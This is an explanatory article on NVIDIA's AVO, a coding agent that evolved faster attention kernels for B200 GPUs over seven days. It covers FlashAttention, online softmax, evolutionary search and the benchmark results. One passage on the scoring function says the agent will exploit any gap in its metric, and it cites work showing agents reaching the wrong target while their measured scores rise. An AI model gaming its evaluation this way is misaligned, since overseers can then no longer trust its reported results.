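# AVO: the NVIDIA agent that outperformed expert-written GPU attention kernels

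## Background: GPU kernels, attention and evolutionary search

Agentic Variation Operators (AVO) is a method for improving programs by evolutionary search, in which an AI coding agent produces each new version. Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA described it in March 2026. Their main test was attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. The agent spent seven days, without human help, rewriting attention code for the B200, one of NVIDIA's data center graphics processors (GPUs). *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting code ran up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 (FA4), the newest open-source attention code for that generation of chips, and up to 3.5% faster than the attention code in cuDNN, NVIDIA's closed-source library for deep learning. Specialists had spent months tuning both by hand, so a margin of a few percent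 deserves a close look.

### Kernels and where the time goes

A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU and carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. It loads its inputs from the GPU's main memory, computes on them with many threads at once, and writes the outputs back. Running a language model means launching a long series of kernels. According to *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026), most models share a small set of them: matrix multiplication, attention and its variants, a combined kernel for "mixture-of-experts" layers, and the kernels that pick the next word.

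A few kernels account for most of the time a GPU spends running a language model. The GPU processes the whole prompt at once during prefill, then generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time during decode. In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) profiled several open models on A100s, an older NVIDIA data center GPU. The five most time-consuming kernels took more than 90% of prefill time and more than 85% of decode time.

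Attention usually doesn't take the largest share of a language model's running time. *PipeWeave* (Zhang, Cui et al., 2026) breaks down the running time of Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, on four A100s with sequences of 8,192 tokens. Matrix multiplication took 72.7% of prefill and 65.1% of decode, while attention took 8.2% and 17.8%. On the more recent Hopper generation, *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) reports that the smaller Llama-3-8B took 5.27 milliseconds to decode one token with 2,048 tokens of context. The feed-forward layers, which are mostly matrix multiplication, took 63.7% of that time and attention took 30.8%.

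Attention's share of the work grows with the length of the text. In prefill, the work in the feed-forward layers grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the work in attention grows with the square of that number. Somewhere above 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention becomes the largest part of the work in both phases. This can happen much earlier. For a model of Llama-3-8B's size in decode, Wang and colleagues put the crossover at 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as the bottleneck of large language models, which is fair for long documents and large codebases but overstates its share in a short chat.

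### Inside a B200

The B200 belongs to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the successor to Hopper. It has 148 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each with its own arithmetic units and small, fast memories. A kernel divides its work into thread blocks, and each block runs on one SM. Within a block, each group of 32 threads forms a warp and executes together. If the threads take different paths at a branch in the code, the warp has to execute both, so programmers try to keep all 32 on the same path. Four neighboring warps make a warpgroup of 128 threads.

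Speed depends heavily on where the data sits. The main memory of the GPU (high-bandwidth memory, or HBM) is large and comparatively slow. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, gave figures for the A100: 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second from HBM, against roughly 19 from the on-chip memory, which holds only 192 kilobytes per SM. On a B200 three kinds of on-chip storage matter for attention:

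- Shared memory is open to all threads of a block. An SM can read 128 bytes from it per clock cycle, no more than on Hopper.
- Registers hold the values a thread is working on at the moment. Chen and colleagues count a fixed budget of 2,048 warp-registers per SM, where one warp-register is one register for each of a warp's 32 threads. At four bytes each that comes to 256 kilobytes. A thread that needs more registers than it has must "spill" values to slower memory.
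- Tensor memory is new with Blackwell: 256 kilobytes per SM, wired to the tensor cores and meant for their intermediate results.

Tensor cores multiply matrices. On the B200, they perform 8,192 operations per clock cycle per SM, twice as many as on Hopper. They also work asynchronously. One thread starts a multiplication and continues without waiting for the result, which is written to tensor memory later.

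With asynchronous execution, one warp may read a memory location before another warp's result has reached it. Kernels guard against this with barriers, where warps wait for each other, and with memory fences. A memory fence is an instruction that orders memory operations, so that other threads see what a thread wrote before the fence before they see anything it writes afterwards. A blocking fence makes the thread wait until its earlier operations have finished, while a lighter, non-blocking fence enforces the order without making it wait.

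### Attention without the full score matrix

For every token of a text the model computes three vectors of d numbers each, a query, a key and a value. Stacked up for N tokens, they form the matrices Q, K and V, and attention is

O = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The product QKᵀ contains one score for every pair of tokens. Softmax replaces each score s with exp(s) and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so the weights in each row are positive and add up to 1. Each row of the output O is an average of the value vectors, weighted by the corresponding row of weights.

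Models run many attention computations, called heads, in parallel. In multi-head attention (MHA), every query head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention (GQA), several query heads share one set of keys and values. Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This roughly halves the computation.

For long texts, the N×N score matrix is far too large for any on-chip memory. In the longest case in the AVO tests, 32,768 tokens with d = 128, Q takes up about 8 megabytes per head at two bytes per number, while the score matrix has over a billion entries and takes up about 2.1 gigabytes per head. A straightforward implementation therefore spends most of its time moving data, because it writes the scores to HBM, reads them back to apply softmax, writes the resulting weights to HBM, and reads those back to multiply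 them by V.

Dao and colleagues removed this traffic with FlashAttention. The kernel cuts Q, K and V into blocks small enough for on-chip memory. For each block of queries, it works through the keys and values block by block and accumulates the output, which gives the exact result without ever storing the full matrix. The number of HBM accesses falls from the order of Nd + N² to the order of N²d²/M, where M is the size of the on-chip memory. The saving is large because d² is many times smaller than M. In a test of the forward and backward passes of GPT-2 medium on an A100, memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The new kernel was faster even though it did more arithmetic than the old one (75.2 billion operations against 66.6 billion).

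Working in blocks is awkward for softmax, which needs the total of the whole row. Practical code also subtracts the row's largest score from every score before taking exponentials, because the exponential of a large number overflows. The subtraction doesn't change the result, since it scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor, but it requires finding the maximum first. The usual "safe" softmax therefore passes over the data three times. *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018) introduced a version that finds the maximum and the total in a single pass.

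The method, online softmax, keeps three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far (m), the sum of exponentials so far (ℓ) and the unnormalized output so far (O). When a new block arrives with scores sᵢ and values vᵢ, the kernel updates them like this:

m′ = max(m, largest sᵢ)

ℓ′ = exp(m − m′) · ℓ + Σ exp(sᵢ − m′)

O′ = exp(m − m′) · O + Σ exp(sᵢ − m′) · vᵢ

The factor exp(old maximum − new maximum) converts the earlier results to the new scale. After the last block, the kernel divides O by ℓ.

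To see how the factor works, suppose one query attends to two blocks of two keys each, and the values are single numbers. The first block has scores 1 and 2 and values 10 and 20. The maximum score is 2, so the exponentials are exp(−1) = 0.368 and exp(0) = 1. That gives ℓ = 1.368 and O = 0.368 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 23.68.

The second block has scores 4 and 3 and values 30 and 40. The maximum rises from 2 to 4, so the rescaling factor is exp(2 − 4) = 0.135. The new exponentials are 1 and 0.368. So ℓ = 0.135 × 1.368 + 1.368 = 1.553, and O = 0.135 × 23.68 + 30 + 14.72 = 47.92. The output is 47.92 / 1.553 = 30.86, exactly what softmax over all four scores at once would give. Without the rescaling factor, the two blocks would count equally and the output would be 25.

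### How FlashAttention-4 divides the work

FlashAttention moved the limit from memory traffic to computation, and Blackwell then shifted it toward the exponentials in the softmax. Blackwell's tensor cores are twice as fast as Hopper's, but each SM still computes only 16 exponentials per clock cycle. Zadouri and colleagues calculated the effect for one tile of 128 queries against 128 keys with d = 128. The two matrix multiplications take 4 × 128³ / 8,192 = 1,024 cycles, and the exponentials take 128² / 16 = 1,024 cycles. At Hopper's rate, the multiplications would have taken 2,048 cycles, long enough to hide the softmax behind them. On a B200, a kernel that alternates between multiplications and exponentials leaves its tensor cores idle at least half the time.

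FA4 runs matrix multiplication and softmax at the same time, on different data. Each thread block handles two tiles of 128 queries. While the tensor cores multiply matrices for one tile, other warps compute softmax for the other, and then the two tiles switch. Each group of warps has a fixed role, which is called warp specialization.

| Role | Warps | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Load, matrix multiplication and final store | 4 | Fetch tiles of Q, K and V; start the tensor cores on QKᵀ and on the weights times V; write out the finished result |
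| Softmax | 8 (4 per query tile) | Read scores from tensor memory, find each row's maximum, take exponentials, put the weights back |
| Correction | 4 | Rescale the running output when a maximum rises; divide by the total at the end |

Each softmax thread handles one whole row of 128 scores, so threads don't need to exchange values to find the maximum. A row that long fills many registers, so the softmax warps store the weights in portions, and the second multiplication starts once three quarters of them are stored. The two softmax groups also compute their exponentials at different times so that they don't compete for the same slow unit.

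Zadouri and colleagues further reduced the load on that unit by computing 10 to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on the ordinary arithmetic units. The polynomial is less accurate than the hardware unit at full precision, but the difference almost disappears after rounding to BF16, the 16-bit format the kernel uses for the weights.

FA4 can give rescaling its own warps because it keeps the running output in tensor memory, where a separate group can reach it, so the softmax warps do not have to stop. FA4 also skips most of the rescaling. If the maximum has not risen, the factor is 1 and no rescaling is needed. If it has risen only a little, the kernel can keep the old maximum, as long as it uses the same one for O and ℓ. In the example above, keeping 2 as the reference makes the second block's exponentials exp(2) = 7.39 and exp(1) = 2.72. The sums grow to ℓ = 11.48 and O = 354.1, but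 their ratio is still 30.86. The only risk is that the numbers grow too large, so FA4 rescales when the factor would shrink earlier results more than 256-fold. If any of a warp's 32 threads needs the correction, the whole warp performs it.

Causal masking adds a scheduling problem because query tiles late in the sequence have far more keys to process than early ones. FA4 starts the longest jobs first, so that no SM is left with a long one at the end. On a Hopper-generation H200, this ordering raised throughput by 4 to 8% for multi-head attention.

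The finished kernel reached 1,613 TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second), about 71% of the B200's theoretical maximum. Engineers have kept looking for improvements. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (October 2026) revisits the correction step. For causal attention, it fixes each row's reference value from the first block of keys that the row may attend to, and it recomputes any tile that fails a numerical check.

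### The people behind the two baselines

FA4 has six authors, from Princeton University, Meta, Colfax Research, NVIDIA, Georgia Tech and Together AI. Tri Dao, the last author, also led the original FlashAttention. An NVIDIA team wrote cuDNN's attention kernel, with the advantage of working at the company that designs the chip.

The cuDNN and FA4 kernels share some techniques. FA4 ran 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13 in the forward pass, but from versions 9.13 and 9.14 onward, FA4's developers helped the cuDNN team adopt some of their techniques, and recent cuDNN versions perform about the same as FA4. The AVO paper uses cuDNN 9.19.1 as a baseline, which already contained ideas from FA4, its other baseline. Timmy Liu of NVIDIA co-wrote both the FA4 and AVO papers.

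Chen and colleagues say that each kernel takes months of manual optimization on Blackwell. The FA4 team first released code eight months before its blog post on *FlashAttention-4* and kept improving it in between. PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* explains that FlashAttention-3 does not run on Blackwell because NVIDIA replaced the tensor core instructions it relies on, so the team could not simply carry it over. PyTorch, a widely used deep learning framework, had a compiler-generated attention kernel, but it was much slower than cuDNN on Blackwell. PyTorch's developers describe the overlapping of tiles as "low-level choreography" that general-purpose compilers cannot easily find. If neither a compiler nor a quick port is enough, the remaining options are expert labor and some kind of automated search.

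### Evolutionary search before AVO

Evolutionary search improves a solution by making variants, testing them and building on the ones that do well. It keeps a population P of candidates, each with its score. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Vary(Pₜ)

Pₜ₊₁ = Update(Pₜ, (xₜ₊₁, f(xₜ₊₁)))

Here x is a candidate, such as the source code of a kernel, and f is the scoring function, such as a test of the kernel's correctness and speed. Vary, the variation operator, makes a new candidate from existing ones. Update adds the candidate and its score to the population and may drop weak members. In classical evolutionary search, Vary consists of random mutations and crossover, which splices two candidates together. Most random edits to program code break it, and designing better edit rules by hand requires knowledge of each problem.

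Language models offered a way out, since they can propose edits that make sense. Two systems from Google DeepMind set the pattern, and both split the variation operator in two:

Vary(Pₜ) = Generate(Sample(Pₜ))

Sample picks earlier candidates to build on, and Generate writes a new one from them. The language model does the second job only.

FunSearch came first, in December 2023, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023). It kept its programs in several separate populations, or "islands", and for each new attempt it chose an island at random and drew two programs from it. To draw each program, it grouped the island's programs by their results and picked a group with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T sets how strongly high scores count. Within the group it favored shorter programs.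 It then put the two programs into a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, followed by the heading of an empty third function for the language model to fill in. An evaluator ran the new function, discarded it if it failed, and otherwise stored it with its score. Every four hours, FunSearch wiped the weaker half of the islands and restarted each from the best program of a surviving island.

FunSearch needed on the order of a million samples from its language model. It found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line, larger than any such set known before, but only four of 140 runs produced it.

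In May 2025, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) extended the approach from single functions of 10 to 20 lines to whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language. It needed thousands of samples where FunSearch had used millions. Its best-known result was a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that had stood for 56 years. Google also used it on GPU-style engineering problems, including kernels for training its own models. The loop remained much as before. A database supplies a parent program and some others as inspiration, a prompt builder combines them into a prompt, and the model returns an edit. The software then applies the edit, scores the resulting program and stores it in the database.

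The separation had some exceptions. AlphaEvolve could have a model suggest instructions for later prompts, or grade programs on qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity. The prompt builder could also include test results in a later prompt. But the model in each system did not choose which earlier programs to read or when to run a test, and it could not repair a faulty edit before the software scored it.

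This is a minor limitation for many problems, because it is easy to generate another sample. Chen and colleagues argue that it matters most for code that experts have already optimized close to the hardware's limits, where progress requires reading manuals, measuring where the time goes, and fixing one's own mistakes many times before a version is worth scoring. Human engineers work this way, and AVO gives all of Vary to an agent that can do the same.

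## How the AVO agent works

AVO keeps the outer loop of evolutionary search and replaces what happens inside Vary. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, fixed software picked earlier programs and a language model wrote a new one from them. Chen and colleagues hand both jobs, and the testing as well, to a single coding agent:

Vary(Pₜ) = Agent(Pₜ, K, f)

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It opens files, edits code, runs commands, reads the output and chooses its next action. The AVO agent looks up earlier programs and documentation when it needs them.

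Two earlier systems had already changed parts of the old scheme. LoongFlow has its model plan a change, write it and summarize the lessons, always in that order. TTT-Discover retrains the language model during the search, so Generate improves as the search runs, but a fixed rule still picks the program to build on. The AVO agent decides the order of work itself and can change it from one step to the next.

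### The lineage, the knowledge base and the scoring function

Pₜ is the lineage, which contains every version committed so far and its score: (x₁, f(x₁)), (x₂, f(x₂)) and so on up to (xₜ, f(xₜ)). Each x is the complete source code of an attention kernel. The code is in CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++ for GPUs, with passages in PTX, a lower-level language close to the chip's own instructions. Programmers use PTX when they need control ordinary CUDA code doesn't give, for example over the exact type of memory fence.

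The knowledge base, K, holds CUDA programming guides, the PTX manual, specifications of the Blackwell architecture and the source code of existing kernels, including FA4. The agent could therefore study one of the two kernels it was trying to beat. K stays the same for the whole run, so nothing the agent learns is added to it. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting the agent add its findings in future.

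The scoring function, f, runs a candidate kernel on the GPU, compares its output with that of a reference implementation and measures its throughput in TFLOPS. It returns one number per test configuration, and a kernel that fails the correctness check gets zero. The main run had eight configurations: sequences of 4,096, 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 tokens, each with and without a causal mask.

Ranking two kernels requires combining each one's eight throughput figures. Chen and colleagues chart progress by the geometric mean, calculated separately for causal and non-causal attention. Suppose an edit changes a kernel's throughput from 1,000 to 1,100 TFLOPS in one configuration and from 1,600 to 1,500 in another. The geometric mean rises from 1,265 to 1,285, so the new kernel ranks higher even though it is 6% slower in the second configuration.

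### One variation step

The agent typically starts a step by reading, and it often compares the profiles of several earlier kernels. A profile records what the hardware does while a kernel runs, such as how long warps wait at a barrier or whether threads spill registers to slower memory. From the profiles, the agent guesses what is slowing the kernel down.

It then consults K to find out what the hardware allows. A B200 has strict rules about which warps can access which memory and when a result is safe to read. An edit that breaks them may fail to compile or, worse, compile but sometimes give wrong answers. The agent then edits the CUDA and PTX code, compiles it, and calls f.

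Most attempts fail at this point because the code doesn't compile, the output is wrong, or the kernel is correct but slower. The agent reads the error message or the new profile, works out a cause, changes the code and tries again. It repeats this cycle until it has a version it can commit, which ends the step and adds xₜ₊₁ to the lineage. In early steps, the agent tended to make large structural changes borrowed from the reference kernels in K, and in later steps it tended to fine-tune the code using the profiler.

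A step of AVO involves much more work than a step of AlphaEvolve, which consists of one edit and one score. In seven days the agent committed 40 versions but explored more than 500 directions, each of which could involve several edits and tests. Comparing the 40 versions with the thousands of samples that AlphaEvolve draws would therefore greatly understate how much work AVO did.

*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether running experiments between submissions helps agents write better programs. It used two problems outside GPU programming: packing items into bins as they arrive, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. Some agents could write and run their own experiments before submitting a program for scoring, while otherwise identical agents could not. Each run submitted 90 programs, and the researchers repeated it five times with each of three language models. With every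 model, the agents that could experiment ended with better programs on average, both on the hidden test cases and on new ones.

Peng and colleagues also cite Vesper, a system whose developers found that, for the same number of tokens, reasoning more about fewer candidates worked better than generating more candidates. Both results favor long, careful steps like AVO's. But packing and scheduling rules are much simpler than attention kernels, so these results are indirect evidence at best.

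AgenticEvolve counts every official scoring against a fixed budget and hides the test cases from its agent. The AVO agent, by contrast, can call f as often as time allows, and f contains the same benchmark that Chen and colleagues later used to compare the finished kernel with FA4 and cuDNN.

### The commit rule

AVO adds a new version to the lineage only if it passes the correctness checks and its benchmark score is at least as high as the best in the lineage. AVO stores each accepted version and its score as a commit in git, the standard tool for tracking code changes.

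The agent can commit a version that only ties on speed, so it can keep a reorganization of the code that makes a later improvement possible. In the recorded history, several versions in a row sometimes ran at about the same speed.

The rule applies only to commits. While working on a step, the agent may make the kernel slower, or break it and repair it, as long as the version it commits is at least as fast as the record. Failed attempts never enter the lineage, but they stay in the agent's memory, where they are often useful. For example, if a change made the kernel slower by using too many registers, the agent can try it again once another edit has freed some.

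### Memory and the supervisor

The agent's memory is its conversation history, which accumulates edits, compiler messages, profiles and the agent's reasoning. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and a week of compiler output easily exceeds that limit. In an August blog post, NVIDIA (2026) says AVO's memory is designed to preserve progress beyond a single context window, so the agent can resume from the current state without reconstructing the search.

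In AgenticEvolve, for example, when the conversation fills a set share of the context window, the agent writes a summary of what it has tried, what failed and what it plans next, then continues from that summary. Any such summary loses detail. In AVO, the git record preserves the exact code and score of each committed version, but the lineage has no such record of failed attempts.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* that agents running a long search can drift as logs and hypotheses pile up in memory, and can hold on to outdated assumptions. AVO has a supervisor to take a fresh look at the search, which Chen and colleagues call "self-supervision".

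The supervisor watches for two kinds of trouble. The agent may stall because it has run out of ideas along its current line of work, or it may go around in circles, making edit after edit without raising the score. In the runs that Chen and colleagues examined, this happened in three typical ways:

- The agent fixed one compilation error only to uncover another.
- It alternated between a fast kernel with wrong output and a correct one that was slower.
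- Its edits kept slowing the kernel down because they used too many registers or left too little work running in parallel.

When the supervisor detects such a pattern, it reviews the search so far and suggests several new directions. The main agent still decides what to inspect, change and test. The supervisor does nothing while the search is making progress.

FunSearch reset its weaker islands on a fixed schedule, whether or not they were stuck. In *Harnessing Agentic Evolution*, a second agent also intervenes between stretches of search, rewriting the instructions, tools or notes that the first agent uses. AVO's supervisor makes a smaller intervention, but in later tests AVO lost much more speed without the supervisor than without the knowledge base.

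### What "without human intervention" means

Chen and colleagues write that the seven-day run involved no human intervention. However, people had made many decisions before it started, and some of those applied throughout the run.

| Part of the search | Set by people | Left to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fast attention on a B200 in eight configurations | Which bottleneck to attack |
| Code | The starting program x₀ | Every later edit |
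| Information | The contents of K, including FA4's source code | What to read, and when |
| Testing | The reference output, benchmark and timing method | When to test, and what else to measure |
| Acceptance | The commit rule | Which versions to put forward |
| Stagnation | The design of the supervisor | What to do with its suggestions |
| Time | Seven days | When to abandon a direction |

The phrase therefore applies to the right-hand column for the seven days of the run, when nobody wrote code or steered the search. The researchers later prompted the agent to adapt its finished kernel for grouped-query attention, but they gave it no guidance on how to do so.

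*FreeEvolve* (Kong, Hui et al., 2026) offers a stricter standard for this kind of autonomy. In its system, people fix the goal, the evaluation rules and the resource limits, and the agent decides which tests to run, which candidates to keep and when to stop. AVO falls somewhat short of this standard because people set its commit rule and the supervisor could redirect the search.

Giving AVO more freedom would not necessarily have produced a better kernel. In experiments by Kong and colleagues, control over the search was of little use to an agent until it had good guidance on how to run one. Their agent's task was to improve the prompts and workflows of other agents. With simple handwritten instructions, it raised the other agents' scores by at most 1.1 percentage points. After the researchers had it refine those instructions over many complete runs, it raised the scores of fresh agents by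 2.2 to 13.8 points.

The scoring function is probably the most important item in the middle column, because the agent optimizes whatever it measures. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows this in a mathematical model of agents that produce variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. If the evaluation has the wrong target, trying more variants only brings the agents to the wrong result faster, while their measured performance keeps rising. A kernel's speed and correctness are easier to define than most goals, but someone still has to choose the sequence lengths and decide how much numerical error to accept, and the agent will exploit any gap these choices leave.

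The agent's knowledge base included FA4, so it started with access to a finished expert design, with its division of labor among warps and its tricks for softmax. As late as version 32, the agent's kernel divided registers among the warps in the same proportions as FA4. The seven-day run is evidence that an agent can improve on published expert work when it has access to that work. The run did not test whether the agent could have found such a design from the manuals alone.

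### The model behind the agent

The agent runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the current version of the paper. The first version, from March 2026, said only that "frontier LLMs" powered it. Both versions describe the software around the model as a general-purpose coding agent that NVIDIA developed internally. It can edit code, run shell commands, navigate files and retrieve documentation. The researchers made no changes to it for kernel work, and K and f supplied everything specific to attention.

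Because AVO uses a commercially available model and a general agent, the approach should carry over to other tasks more easily than if NVIDIA had trained a model on GPU code or built an agent specifically for attention kernels. NVIDIA has since run AVO with Claude Opus 5 and, in limited tests, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders still can't repeat the original run exactly, because they would need NVIDIA's internal agent as well as the model.

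The March version described the method and reported the attention results, but had no experiments isolating AVO's parts. The current version adds those experiments, comparisons against other evolutionary systems, five more kernels, tests on input sizes outside the original benchmark, and a section on limitations. The main results for the seven-day run are the same in both.

### Is it still evolution?

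Evolutionary search normally uses a population of competing candidates. The seven-day run had a single line of descent, with each version at least matching the best before it. That seems more like hill climbing, a search that accepts any change that doesn't make the result worse.

Textbooks don't sharply distinguish evolutionary algorithms from hill climbing. The simplest evolutionary algorithm, the (1+1) EA, has one parent and makes one child by random mutation. The child replaces the parent if it is no worse, which is the same test as AVO's commit rule. *Tight Bounds on the Optimization Time of the (1+1) EA* (2011) describes this algorithm as a simple hill climber, and *Optimal resampling for the noisy OneMax problem* (2016) treats a form of random hill climbing as an evolutionary algorithm with a population of one. Peng and colleagues note that LLaMEA, an earlier system for designing optimization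 algorithms, used a (1+1) scheme with a language model making the mutations.

AVO differs from an ordinary hill climber in two ways. A hill climber makes a small change to its current position, tests it once and moves or stays, so it gets stuck when no single small change brings an improvement. An AVO step can last for hours, and the agent can work through many slower versions on the way to a better one before it commits. A hill climber also keeps no record of earlier positions, whereas the AVO agent can reread the whole lineage and combine a technique from an early version with one from a later version. Chen and colleagues call this "lineage-internal semantic crossover". The agent reimplements the two ideas so that they work in the same kernel, rather than splicing source text.

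They acknowledge that all the parents in this crossover come from one trajectory, which is a disadvantage compared with a population. An approach that starts slowly but has more potential may never get enough attention if a faster-improving one already holds the record. *AgentGA* (2026), in which agents develop code along three parallel lineages, gives an idea of how often early leaders are overtaken. In 8 of the 14 runs that lasted at least ten iterations, the lineage that finished best was not leading at the halfway point. Of the agent runs that the final winners descended from, 44.2% had never held the overall best result. Building only on the record holder would have cut off many of these lineages.

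Doing so may have reduced performance only slightly, since the best and worst of the three lineages typically ended 0.62% apart. But on the multi-head attention benchmark that guided the seven-day run, AVO's lead over cuDNN was at most 3.5%, so even small differences could matter. Chen and colleagues don't claim that AVO finds the best possible kernel. The result depends on the time available and the model's ability.

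The NVIDIA researchers say that AVO defines a variation operator and leaves the population open. The same agent could work within islands, an archive or a single lineage, and they chose a single lineage to isolate the operator's effect. This is a fair defense of the name, because an operator can be evolutionary even if a particular run has no population. Lecture notes from the University of Virginia's *Module* on coding agents similarly describe AVO as the familiar loop of planning, acting and observing inside an evolutionary outer loop. The seven-day run itself, though, is more accurately described as hill climbing by an agent with a good memory. The current version of the paper includes a preliminary test that is closer to evolution in the usual sense, in which eight lineages shared their kernels every four hours and ended ahead of the best of eight isolated runs.

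## The seven-day run on multi-head attention

Chen and colleagues had the agent work for seven days on only the forward pass of multi-head attention on a B200. This pass turns queries, keys and values into an output. The agent didn't work on the backward pass, which computes gradients for training and takes about 2.5 times as many operations. It didn't work on decode either, since every test used prefill shapes.

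### The benchmark

Most of the test design comes from the FA4 paper. Zadouri and colleagues measured their kernel at sequence lengths from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens and with several head dimensions (the d in the attention formula). Chen and colleagues kept the four longest lengths and a single head dimension, 128. The model they simulate has 16 heads and stores its numbers in BF16. Every batch contains 32,768 tokens, so the GPU receives eight texts of 4,096 tokens, four of 8,192, two of 16,384 or one of 32,768. They test each length with and without a causal mask, which gives the eight configurations of the scoring function.

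The researchers ran AVO's kernel, cuDNN 9.19.1 and FA4 (commit 71bf77c of its public code) on their own B200s, with CUDA 13.1 and PyTorch 2.10.0. The version numbers matter because both baselines keep changing. For example, cuDNN 9.13 was clearly slower than FA4, and a comparison with it would have made AVO look much better.

Chen and colleagues also took the timing script from the FA4 repository. The FA4 protocol is to run a kernel five times to warm up, then average ten timed runs. They repeated each experiment ten times to get a mean and a standard deviation, so each throughput figure is based on about 100 timed runs.

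Because the total is fixed at 32,768 tokens, changing the sequence length changes how much work each thread block does but not the number of thread blocks. In a kernel organized like FA4, a thread block handles 256 queries of one head. With 16 heads, that makes 2,048 thread blocks at every sequence length, or about 14 for each of the B200's 148 SMs. Without a mask, each thread block processes 32 blocks of 128 keys when the sequences have 4,096 tokens, and 256 blocks when there is one sequence of 32,768. Relative to the useful work, starting and finishing a thread block therefore takes about eight times as long at 4,096 tokens as at 32,768. This is one reason why attention kernels usually reach their best throughput on long sequences.

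### From TFLOPS to milliseconds

The benchmark calculates throughput by dividing a fixed number of operations by the measured running time. Multiplying Q by Kᵀ produces N² scores, and each score takes d multiplications and d additions, so this step takes 2N²d operations. Multiplying the weights by V takes the same number. The total is 4N²d for each head and each sequence, and the benchmark halves it under a causal mask. The count excludes exponentials, maxima and rescaling, so doing more of them doesn't raise a kernel's measured throughput.

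For one text of 32,768 tokens without a mask, the formula gives

4 × 32,768² × 128 × 16 ≈ 8.80 trillion operations.

Chen and colleagues report a maximum throughput of 1,668 TFLOPS for AVO. At that rate, the calculation takes 8.80 / 1,668 seconds, or 5.27 milliseconds.

The peak probably belongs to exactly this configuration. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *JustGoal*, tested how well a coding agent writes kernels when it receives only a goal, and they timed AVO's released kernel for comparison. Their measurement for the single long text without a mask was also 5.27 milliseconds. They covered four of the eight configurations, and the formula converts their times into throughput:

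| Configuration | Operations (trillions) | Time (ms) | Throughput (TFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 texts of 4,096 tokens, non-causal | 1.10 | 0.699 | 1,573 |
| 8 texts of 4,096 tokens, causal | 0.55 | 0.395 | 1,392 |
| 1 text of 32,768 tokens, non-causal | 8.80 | 5.27 | 1,669 |
| 1 text of 32,768 tokens, causal | 4.40 | 2.69 | 1,635 |

These times come from a different method, which clears the GPU's cache before each measurement, so they give a sense of scale but can't replace the figures in the AVO paper. The calculation that the agent spent a week optimizing takes between 0.4 and 5.3 milliseconds.

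Short causal texts have the lowest throughput in the table, and a small part of the shortfall arises because the formula undercounts their work. If a kernel works in tiles of 128 queries by 128 keys, a text of 4,096 tokens has 32 × 32 = 1,024 tiles. A causal kernel can skip every tile above the diagonal, but it has to compute the 32 tiles on the diagonal in full, even though the mask discards about half of each. The kernel therefore computes 528 tiles, but the formula counts only 512, which leaves out about 3% of the work. For a text of 32,768 tokens, it leaves out 0.4%. The rest of the shortfall probably comes from jobs that are shorter on average and unequal in length.

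### How close the kernel came to the hardware limit

The tensor cores of a B200 can perform at most about 2,250 trillion BF16 operations per second, since each of its 148 SMs can perform 8,192 operations per clock cycle at 1.85 billion cycles per second. AVO's peak of 1,668 TFLOPS is 74% of this limit. FA4's published peak was about 71%, although Zadouri and colleagues measured it on their own machine.

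At the limit, the long non-causal text would take 3.91 milliseconds, so AVO's kernel could in theory gain another 1.36 milliseconds. Much of that gain is unattainable in practice, because the tensor cores would have to stay busy from the first cycle to the last, with no pause to load the first tile or wait at a barrier. The hardware's exponential units would also have to stay busy throughout, because they need 3.92 milliseconds to compute the 17.2 billion exponentials that this text requires.

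A perfect kernel could raise throughput by only 35% over AVO's peak, so gains of a few percent are about what one would expect from any further work on these kernels.

### Results with and without a causal mask

With a causal mask, AVO's kernel beat both baselines at all four sequence lengths. Its throughput was 0.4% to 3.5% higher than cuDNN's and 5.0% to 10.5% higher than FA4's.

Without a mask, the results were weaker. The kernel was 1.8% to 2.4% faster than cuDNN on long sequences, apparently those of 16,384 and 32,768 tokens. At 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, its differences from both baselines were within measurement noise.

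Both of the paper's headline figures, 3.5% over cuDNN and 10.5% over FA4, come from causal attention. The causal half of the benchmark is more useful for language models, because models that generate text use a causal mask. But the 10.5% is the largest gain across eight configurations, measured against the slower of the two baselines.

cuDNN must have been the faster baseline in every causal test. Where AVO led FA4 by at least 5.0% and cuDNN by at most 3.5%, cuDNN itself was at least 1.4% ahead of FA4. Zadouri and colleagues describe recent cuDNN versions as similar to FA4 in speed, which is roughly compatible with the low end of that gap. A user who already picks the faster of the two available kernels gains at most 3.5% from AVO on causal attention, and the larger figure matters mainly to people who need open-source code.

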